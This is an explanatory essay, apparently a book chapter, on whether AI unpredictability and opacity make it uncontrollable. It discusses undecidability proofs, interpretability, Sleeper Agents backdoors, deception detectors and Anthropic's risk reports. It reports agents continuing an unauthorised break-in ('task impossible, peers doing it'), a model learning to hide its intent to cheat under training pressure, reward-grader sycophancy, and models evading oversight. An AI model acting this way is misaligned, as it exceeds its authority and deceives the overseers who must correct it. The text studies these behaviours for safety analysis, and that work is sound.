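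One of the researchers replied on the forum that parts of the team's blog post had been sloppy, and the team revised it. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", while an earlier abstract used "incoherence". But the researcher maintained that the result about long tasks was extremely robust, and thought a model like the one in RobertM's example would be safer because its rare errors would not form a consistent plan.

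A high score can also mean a model is good. In the programming problems, each attempt either passes a given check or fails it. If a model passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its score, the share of error from variance, is p. A model that fails one time in ten therefore scores 0.9 on that check, while one that always fails scores 0. This does not explain why longer attempts were more erratic, since they did about as well as shorter ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions might explain it, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible, whichever model produces it.

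The study also provides little evidence about hidden goals. An accountant who keeps perfect books for years and then steals the company's savings would have an excellent average record. Similarly, a wrong goal that affects a model's behaviour only in rare situations would hardly show up as bias on an exam. The measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that pursued a different wrong goal in each attempt would count as erratic, however persistently it pursued each one. The study therefore gives little support to the conclusion that advanced AI will be too disorganised to be dangerous.

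The distinction still matters for control, because erratic errors are easier to reduce. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers, as theory predicts, but did not change the bias. Voting works similarly. If three copies of a model each independently make a certain mistake 10% of the time, the majority will make it only 2.8% of the time, but copies that all have the same wrong goal will vote for the same wrong action. Averaging also doesn't help much once an agent has done something irreversible.

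*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an incident that looks more like the shared kind of failure. Investigators from the evaluation group METR examined a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face. The agents had recognised that their task didn't allow the attack but carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A vote among those agents might well have approved the attack.

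*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that erratic errors are the more pressing danger, because companies are hurriedly connecting unreliable agents to important systems. It suggests that many of these errors happen when a model loses track of an instruction from much earlier in a task. Developers could test this by repeating the instruction just before the model acts. If the error disappears, they have a way to reduce such errors even though they could not have predicted when one would occur.

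### Why no program can check every program for harm

Some writers argue that control of advanced AI is mathematically impossible. One argument, made in a *PNAS Nexus* study covered by ScienceBlog, is that the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out perfect alignment, or AI that always acts in line with human values. The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program.

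Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether any given program will stop. A programmer could then write a program C that uses H to predict whether C itself will stop. If the prediction is that C will stop, C runs forever, and if the prediction is that C will run forever, C stops. H is wrong about C in both cases, so no such H can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, such as ever printing the word "yes", then no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

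Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to harm. They imagine a checker that examines any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. They then describe a program with two steps:

1. Run some other program, T, which cannot affect the outside world.
2. When T stops, harm people.

A program that runs another program, T, and then does harm will do harm only if T stops. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore find out whether any program stops by putting it in the place of T, which would solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve the halting problem for all programs, so there can be no perfect harm checker. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no checker could contain it.

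### One program is easier than all programs

The proof about the harm checker is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work for every possible program. People who want to control an AI system need to know about that particular system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

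Even a difficult case may have an answer. Suppose a two-step program runs T and then does something harmful, where T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew for certain whether the program would ever do harm. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, so we now know that T never stops and the program is harmless.

The fact that a system could run any program doesn't mean that it will. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, and strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. As CSER points out, this does not make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons. Engineers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

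Another way around the limit set by Turing's proof is to let the checker answer "unknown". *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes tools that try to prove a program will stop. Any definite answer such a tool gives must be correct, but it need not always give one. Turing's proof does not rule this out, because the tool can answer "unknown" about the contrary program C. A cautious user then runs only the programs that the tool has approved. The Linux kernel does something similar with small programs that users want to run inside it. It rejects any that its checker cannot show to be safe, including some that are harmless.

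Developers can also build larger systems from parts they have already checked. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that, starting from a finite set of models and operations with a proven property, one can build infinitely many AI systems that are guaranteed to have it. The hard part would be finding useful starting models that can be proven to have the property.

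Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling. But they think this will not help with superintelligence, because a system needs an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues more generally that proving an AI system safe gets exponentially harder as the system gets smarter. If so, a checker might approve calculators and train-scheduling programs but return "unknown" for every system powerful enough to worry about.

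This is the best reply, and for now it is fairly accurate. A language model with a limit on the length of its answer always stops, so the halting problem does not arise for a single answer. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check one by one. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no fast method works for every network either. Even for simple networks, checking a safety property over all inputs is NP-hard, so the time needed is thought to grow extremely fast in the worst cases. Großmann uses such results to argue against the idea that alignment is solvable, but acknowledges that they concern worst cases and do not show that every restricted system is hard to check.

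Developers also lack a precise statement of what to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues could treat "harm people" as a single command, but real harm depends on what happens in the world after a system acts. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention might have seemed entirely in line with what people wanted, but whether it was harmful would depend on everything people later did with transformers.

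But these difficulties do not prove that control is impossible. A developer who cannot prove anything useful about a model might still be able to prove that the payment software around it never pays out more than €1,000 a day, because that software is short and a person wrote it. Such a proof covers only one kind of harm, and it would not stop a capable model from persuading an employee to raise the limit.

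Turing's and Rice's theorems also apply to phones and word processors. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening an app will not start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the matter. They also say that judgments about whether a machine is harmful could at best have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An arbitrarily small error rate would provide far more safety than people have with cars or medicines.

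The argument from undecidability does not prove that people cannot control AI, because it applies a result about the set of all programs to a single program. Nobody can currently prove that a leading model is safe for all inputs. This supports the demand that companies should not promise certainty, but it does not show that the models will escape control. The theorems also do not favour one side of the public debate. According to ScienceBlog, the *PNAS Nexus* researchers reject the view that AI will destroy humanity, and recommend keeping a variety of AI systems instead of making them all behave alike.

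### Computation without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has given another reason why some systems are hard to predict. The formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without the need for 999 additions. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding out what it will do takes as much work as running it.

One of Wolfram's examples is a row of black and white squares that changes by a fixed rule. A square in the next row is black if the square above and to its left is black, or if at least one of the squares directly above and above to the right is black, but not if both conditions hold. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black square produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram believes there is no quick way to find the middle square of a distant row. Forecasts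 of the chaotic systems discussed earlier fail because of small measurement errors, but here the forecaster knows the rule and the starting row exactly.

The policy writer Dean Ball applies this idea to neural networks in *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Wolfram suggests that requiring networks to be understandable would cut them off from the irreducible processes that make them powerful. Ball concludes that laws that expect perfect explanations from neural networks are "unlikely to age well". He is criticizing a US Senate document that suggests some opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how they work.

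Ball expects engineers to make the systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though never perfectly so, and does not conclude that they are uncontrollable. This is consistent with Wolfram's idea, because a process can obey firm limits even when there is no shortcut to predicting its details. Nobody can work out the path of every air molecule in a tyre, but a mechanic can measure the pressure and fit a valve that keeps it within a safe range.

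Irreducibility also matters less for a system that people can run in advance. If a model were irreducible, nobody could find out its exact reply with much less work than the model itself does. A developer can do that work by running the model on a million prompts before release, or by having a person approve an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Neither method works for long-term effects on the world, since nobody can run the world in advance.

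Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible throughout. The small addition network described earlier was trained in the ordinary way, and researchers found a compact formula for most of what it did. Guide Labs' more readable models came close to the test scores of ordinary ones, which suggests that making a model understandable may sacrifice less performance than Wolfram thinks, at least at moderate sizes. Ball's lesson still holds, because a law that required a complete explanation of every output would rule out all of today's large models, including many useful and harmless ones. But that does not mean a law should never require explanations, since a partial account of why a model refused someone a loan may be both possible and useful.

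Ball also writes that intelligent entities need the freedom to be unpredictable to be intelligent. Deep Blue needed that freedom in choosing its moves, but it did not need access to IBM's bank account to play well. People can let an AI system find its own solution while restricting the means it may use and what it can affect.

### When unpredictability does weaken control

A rider can control a horse without predicting its every movement, by feeling each one and correcting it within a second. This works because the horse gives some warning and most mistakes are reversible. If an AI agent can copy a customer database to a public website in seconds, and its supervisor doesn't read the logs until the next morning, the supervisor will be too late to correct it. The company has to foresee this possibility and block it beforehand, or find some other reason to trust the agent.

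Prediction therefore matters most where people cannot correct mistakes in time, do not know which goals a system will pursue, and cannot reliably limit what it does. A customer-service chatbot with a refund limit does not meet these conditions, and people can control it quite well without knowing what it will write next. A far more capable agent with wide access to other computers might meet all of them. As a claim about AI in general, "AI is uncontrollable because it is unpredictable" is an undermining error, since no nearby true premise supports it. If the claim is only about agents like the second one, it is a misstating error, because the nearest true premise is that people who cannot predict a system need other means of controlling it, and for such agents those means are in doubt.

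The claim that people can always set limits on a system or switch it off needs the same scrutiny. It is true of Deep Blue, which could only choose chess moves. For an agent on the internet, someone has to show that the limits cover the serious ways it could do harm, that the agent cannot get around them, and that a person will notice a problem while switching it off still helps.

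## Is an opaque system dangerous, and a transparent one safe?

How well people understand a system does not by itself determine how dangerous it is, though they often assume that opaque systems are dangerous and transparent ones are safe. The ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers in May 2000, was a short plain-text program. Anyone who opened it in an editor could have read how it would overwrite files and email itself to everyone in the victim's address book. A program that recommends films may be completely opaque and normally do nothing worse than waste people's time. Opacity could still add to a system's danger, and much of the argument about AI is over how much it adds.

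### The argument from powerful black boxes

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the alarmed argument in four steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) Slightly shortened, the steps are:

1. So far, people have developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms involved.
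2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly modifying random ones in the direction of desired behaviour, so they do not understand the mechanisms the systems end up using.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic.

Premise 2 describes training correctly. It also counts in the developers' favour, because they push the system towards behaviour they want. A trained model is therefore less of an unknown than a berry an explorer has just found in a forest.

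Premise 3 is plausible if everything else is equal, since an engineer who knows why a bridge stands can tell which repairs would weaken it. But everything else is rarely equal, because nobody knows how to build a well-understood program with the same abilities as an opaque one. Programmers used to write translation software using rules that people could read, and it made far more mistakes than today's opaque models do. Those mistakes were easier to trace, but a traveller using the software was still worse off.

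Grace and colleagues list two counterarguments themselves. One is that premise 1 may be wrong, since drug developers, for example, often seem to work by trial and error. The other is that the argument doesn't establish how large the risk is. If opacity doubles the chance of a disaster, it could raise it from one in a million to two in a million, which most people would accept for a useful technology, or from 5% to 10%. The four premises are compatible with both cases, so showing that the risk to humanity is large requires other evidence, mainly about how powerful the systems are and what they are likely to do.

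### Medicines, engines and the claim that AI is unprecedented

Amodei goes further than premise 1 and writes that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

Many medical treatments were in use before anyone knew how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out how it relieves pain in 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Steam engines are a weaker example. Thomas Newcomen built one in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of what limits an engine's efficiency, but Newcomen knew what the piston, the boiler and each valve were for. The makers of a language model lack both a general theory of it and a list of its working parts.

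One of Amodei's own footnotes also weakens the claim by listing economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the many systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Most of these are not technologies, however, and arguably few machines have ever been so poorly understood by the people who made them.

The risks of the medicines were made tolerable by precautions that worked even though nobody knew how the drugs did. The most important is the randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the drug or a dummy pill, so that any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. Trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is only about a 26% chance that even one patient will die from it in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. Doctors therefore keep watching for harms after a drug goes on sale, and it helps if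 sales grow slowly.

Thalidomide shows what can happen when a drug is sold without enough testing. A West German company sold it as a sedative from 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, thousands of babies had severe deformities. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. Nobody knew how thalidomide harms a fetus until researchers identified the protein it attaches to in 2010. By then, doctors had been using it again for years, for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. So regulators had made an opaque drug acceptably safe for some patients by controlling who took it.

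Early steam engines were dangerous as well. Boilers exploded so often on American riverboats that Congress required inspections and pressure tests in 1852. Even so, a boiler explosion on the *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865, though it could not spread to other ships.

AI lacks some of these protections. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and replace it before anyone discovers its rare faults. Models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it, which a drug cannot do. Most importantly, people disagree about whether the harm from a very capable system would stay limited. But developers can test a model far more cheaply than a drug, and can withdraw it from their own servers within minutes.

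The claim that AI is unprecedented is therefore too strong, but the error is only a misstated premise. The closest true premise is that some of the precautions that made earlier poorly understood technologies tolerable are missing or weaker for AI. That premise supports Amodei's call for more caution and more research at least as well, and it implies that governments should ask for proper trials, gradual release and limits on the damage.

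### Are human minds black boxes too?

In January 2018 Vijay Pande, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an article in the *New York Times* called "Artificial Intelligence's 'Black Box' Is Nothing to Fear". He argued that human intelligence is a black box too, and we trust doctors anyway.

The argument that we can trust opaque AI systems because we trust opaque humans depends on two unstated assumptions: that human and artificial opacity are of the same kind, and that trust depends only on opacity. Berjon rejects both in *Fear the Black Box*. Nobody asks a doctor which neurons produced a surprising diagnosis, but the doctor can be expected to explain it in steps that a colleague can follow and repeat. If the diagnosis was wrong, they can find the step that caused the error. When a machine-learning system makes a surprising diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether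 the cause is a brilliant insight or a bug.

Berjon may be too generous to people. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and none of them mentioned position. Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59, described earlier, was wrong in a similar way.

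A doctor's reasons can be useful even if they are not what caused the diagnosis. If the doctor points to a shadow on an X-ray, a colleague can look at the X-ray. Similarly, a computer can check every line of a mathematical proof even if the model that wrote it is completely opaque. How a model found its answer hardly matters if someone can check the answer itself, but it matters a lot when nobody can check in time, as with a judgement about whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release.

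Berjon thinks we should refuse black-box decisions as far as possible, but he does not conclude that people should fear AI. Where the benefits are too great to give up, he thinks we should test algorithms that affect people's lives as thoroughly as we test drugs. He adds that if software can replace brains in making decisions, it needs equivalent safeguards. That turns Pande's comparison into an argument for more regulation. Doctors need a degree, supervised practice and a licence they can lose, so if a medical AI is no more opaque than a doctor, that is a reason to hold it to a similar standard.

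### The announcement that the problem was solved

But in 2023, five years after Pande's article, his firm told the US president that the black-box problem had been solved, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. It added that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the signatories of the statement were Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta; the programmer John Carmack; the economist Tyler Cowen; and about a dozen others. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was among the researchers who objected. Martin Casado, the partner who later admitted that the claim was false, had also made it at a US Senate forum. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far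 as they know, neither the firm nor any of the signatories corrected the record with either government.

The inference would have been faulty even if the claim had been true. If researchers could explain everything an open model does, a criminal could still download it and use it to write convincing fraudulent emails. The explanation might also make it easier to remove any safeguards.

### What publishing the weights reveals

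The firm's statement also encouraged confusion between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and models that people understand. *Who's been regulating my AI?*, an SCL article about a House of Lords report on language models, notes that publishing a model's parameters does not explain its decisions.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* uses the example of a car's differential to show that a complete description of a system may not explain how it works. A differential is the set of gears that lets the wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. If someone asks how it works, an account of the quantum fields in the steel would be true but useless, because the person wants to know about the gears. A model's weights are a complete description of it in the same unhelpful way, because anyone could use them to calculate the next word and still not know why the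 model produces that word.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice similarly distinguished disclosing a formula from explaining a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

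Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to study but harder to control. Outsiders can test the model as often as they like, and much of the research on how language models work internally uses open ones such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen. But SCL notes that closed models can have more safety controls, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The white-box argument

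A better reassuring argument also starts from access to the weights. In *AI is easy to control* (November 2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that neural networks are white boxes. They meant that developers can read and change everything inside one with almost no effort or expense, not that developers understand what they read. So a language model can be a white box in their sense and a black box in Amodei's, and people who argue about which it "really" is often mean different things by the terms.

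Belrose and Pope compared shaping an AI's values to bringing up a child. Parents can only praise, punish, explain and set an example. They cannot adjust their child's synapses, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent. Developers have far more precise tools, so their task should be easier.

Full access to a network helps enormously with training. Without access to the inside of the network, a developer who wanted to know how each parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model affects its error on some text would have to nudge one parameter at a time and run the model again, which would take 70 billion runs. With access, the developer can use calculus to compute all 70 billion effects with about as much work as three runs. Developers can also copy a model or return it to an earlier state, which no parent or teacher can do with a child.

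However, training reduces only the error that developers measure, on the examples they use. If people reward a confident wrong answer because it sounds right, the same precise tools will make the model better at sounding right. If a bad disposition never affects the model's replies during training, it causes no error, so the slopes don't directly lead the software to remove it. Belrose and Pope expected training to break up the machinery behind a secret plot anyway, because the task could use those parameters.

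*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, partly tests that expectation. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. This shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that the behaviour arises by itself, since the researchers planted it on purpose.

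A few months later, another team at Anthropic found that a simple detector could use these models' activations to predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. Training had failed to remove the fault even with access to the weights, but that access made the fault easy to detect. Detection may have been easier than usual, though, because a fault that researchers plant deliberately could be more conspicuous than one that develops unnoticed.

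### Reading a model and steering it

Finding a fault is also different from fixing it. Since 1993, doctors have been able to detect the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, but three decades later they still had no treatment that slowed the disease. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* likewise argues that reading what goes on inside a model helps people point it in the right direction, but does not by itself let them shape it as they want.

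A developer with a detector for bad thoughts could try to control a model by penalising it during training whenever the detector finds one, but this can backfire. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported an experiment with a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its intention to cheat beforehand. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it cheated less at first, but with enough training it learned to cheat without writing down the intention. The experiment used the model's written reasoning, which may be easier to hide than its activations. Still, training a model against a detector risks making the detector unreliable.

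### Could interpretability reliably detect deception?

Amodei's strongest reason for wanting to see inside models is that their behaviour is a poor guide to deception. He compares testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to find problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

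Nanda, who had objected to the Andreessen Horowitz statement, also warned against expecting too much of interpretability, his own field. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor outside testing was on course to give high confidence that a very advanced system was safe. Current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so although finding something bad is informative, a search that finds nothing may have missed deception in the unexplained part. He still thought the research was worth doing as one of several imperfect layers of defence.

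An exercise that Amodei describes gives his side some support. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, and other teams tried to find it. The fault was a habit of tailoring its answers to the software that graded them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Three of the four teams found the fault. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. This access clearly helped, although the training data may have helped as much as the interpretability tools.

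In a study from early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a detector that read a Llama model's activations. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in the tests, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. But deception in real use is presumably rare. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones. At those rates, the detector would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A company could use the alarms to decide which conversations to look at more closely, but could not treat any one alarm as proof of deception.

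Checking whether a detector works is also hard. In November 2025 Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Nanda pointed out that testing one requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and argued that the field did not yet have them. A model that lies while playing a spy in a game may only be following the rules, and a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken. A detector could recognise role-play very well and still miss a model that was trying to mislead its developers.

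Interpretability can already find some faults, but a clean result does not prove that a system is safe. Doctors treat brain scans in roughly the same way.

### A judgement of low risk without understanding

People sometimes judge a system safe enough without understanding it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that, as of mid-July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models (goals or tendencies that conflict with what people want) was low. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Much of the case depends on this claim. Anthropic had seen no evidence of severe hidden misalignment, but that is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it.

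In October, three METR researchers assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

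The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

You can safely share a room with a kitten without knowing its temper, because a kitten can't do much harm, but you would want to know much more about a tiger first. Similarly, Jurkovic and colleagues could be unsure what the models tended to do and still judge that the models were probably not capable of causing a catastrophe.

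This kind of reassurance is legitimate, but only while the limits hold. Anthropic seems aware of this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the company judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and applied that judgement to future models only within a stated scope. The August 2026 report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

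The limits on what models can do may already be weakening in one area. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed a separate danger, that AI might take over much of AI development. METR had far more access this time. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that an early warning threshold had already been crossed. If capabilities keep growing, the main reason relied on in October will eventually fail, and people will need evidence about the models' dispositions or the safeguards. Better interpretability could provide some of that evidence.

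### What opacity adds once power and goals are specified

Opacity is not a main step in the most prominent argument that AI will cause human extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its key points are that AI can go far beyond human ability, that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would then be lethally dangerous. For the first point, Bensinger and colleagues cite Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

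Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's technical understanding. Opacity supports the point about goals, because developers who cannot read a system's goals will find it harder to give it the right ones or to notice that they have failed. But being unable to read the goals is not evidence that they are bad. Anyone who thinks they will be bad needs a reason based on how training works, such as the findings on emergent misalignment.

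A simple formula shows where opacity has its effect:

expected harm = chance of a serious fault × chance that nobody catches it in time × damage

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious fault. People might miss the fault 20% of the time if they understand the system well, and 70% of the time if it is opaque. The chance of an uncaught fault is then 2% for the well-understood system and 7% for the opaque one. For a refund chatbot that can lose at most €1,000, opacity raises the expected loss from €20 to €70, and hardly anyone would pay for interpretability research to save €50. For a system that runs a country's electricity grid, the same difference might justify keeping it switched off. These numbers are invented, and opacity may also make faults more likely, but its importance still depends on how much damage the system could do.

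Opacity matters most when a system is powerful and nobody knows its goals. If people knew that a powerful system had harmful goals, they could conclude that it was dangerous without considering its opacity. If they knew that it was competent and had good goals, they might not mind being unable to follow its reasoning. Amodei points out that opacity also makes it hard to find solid evidence of a danger, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" having deceitful thoughts. He suspects this is one reason the debate has become so polarised.

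The argument "it is opaque, so it is dangerous" contains an error that undermines it when applied to AI in general. Opacity makes faults harder to find, but this supports no conclusion about danger without further premises about what the system could do and why it might do harm. For a very capable system whose goals are in doubt, the argument is only a misstatement of a good one, because opacity removes one of the main ways of finding out whether such a system is safe.

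It is also a mistake to be reassured that a system is safe because it is transparent. Understanding a system helps people find its faults, but someone still has to look for them, know how to correct them, and be willing to stop using the system until they are fixed. Published weights provide even less assurance, because they let people examine a model but currently provide only a small part of the understanding needed to find its faults.

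## If nobody knows what AI will do, what follows about risk and responsibility?

People with opposing views about AI often start from the same premise, that nobody knows what it will do. Some conclude that it will be fine, others that disaster is likely, and others that nobody can assess the risk, regulate AI or be held responsible for the harm it does. The premise is mostly false when applied to how a chatbot will behave next month, since developers can forecast much of that. It is much closer to the truth when applied to AI's effects on the world over several decades, which are usually the subject of these arguments.

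### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

The safe uncertainty fallacy is the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out well. Hardly anyone would reason this way about a strange noise from an aircraft engine. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named the fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of it in response to Cowen's essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on the blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023.

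Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely and human extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also distrusts long arguments about the future, which he thinks make people more pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt. Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge".

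Alexander, who estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, considered three readings of Cowen's argument. The first is that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so we should assume the risk is very low unless someone gives strong evidence against it. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. We would know almost nothing about it, but nobody would call it harmless on the grounds that no starship had killed us before. The estimate of risk also depends on what we compare AI with. None of perhaps a hundred past inventions caused human extinction, but Alexander says that every species that gave rise to a more intelligent successor died out. He offers this second comparison only to show how easily one can pick a convenient one.

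On the second reading, extinction has a 1% chance because it is just one of a hundred possible outcomes. Anyone can lower this estimate by adding outcomes to the list, such as the aliens wanting to study us, trade with us or convert us, without changing anything about the ship. On the third reading, a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

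These replies answer the argument that Alexander attributes to Cowen, but Alexander's quotations leave out important parts of the essay. Cowen expects a lot of harmful disruption and does not say that everything will be fine, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the harm. He supports research on making AI do what people want, and has funded some of it. He also considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if it were radically uncertain whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so the choice is between one uncertain future and another, and AI at least offers large benefits. He adds that waiting might give China the lead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

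This argument is better because it compares going ahead with the alternatives. But the comparison needs forecasts, which Cowen has just said nobody can make. If nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, nobody can foresee that the good will outweigh the bad or that a slower pace would be worse. After the old stability ends, people can still choose among several options and check the risks before committing to one.

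Cowen's historical examples have a weakness too. People can only look back on technologies that did not wipe them out, so his list would contain no extinctions even if the risk had been considerable.

His suspicion of long arguments is better founded. He mentions a nine-part case for doom built on eight new concepts. If each part has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is 39%. If each has a 70% chance, it is only 4%. This is a reason to be less confident in that particular route to disaster, though there may be other routes, and a 4% chance of a disaster on this scale is not small.

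In the inference "nobody knows, so it will be fine", the premise undermines the conclusion, because ignorance can't support a confident forecast of safety. A case for going ahead needs evidence about benefits, rivals and the harm of delay. Cowen offers some, but it has to justify going ahead without relying on the claim that nobody knows. He also thinks the burden of proof lies with those who worry about AI. According to the episode description he quotes in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), they need a more convincing case and are too willing to restrict freedom over an uncertain risk.

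### "Nobody knows, so disaster is likely"

The opposite fallacy, which gets less attention, is that because nobody can tell what a powerful AI would do, it will probably do something terrible. Alexander does not argue this, but a reader could be led to it by his remark that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?"

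That rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose you know nothing about the future of AI and consider three statements: that it will cause extinction this century, that it will cause a permanent dictatorship but not extinction, and that it will do neither. Exactly one must be true, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, but giving each 50% makes 150%. Giving each a third avoids the contradiction, but then the chance of extinction depends on how many other outcomes you happened to list, which is the mistake Alexander found in the argument from a hundred scenarios. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low.

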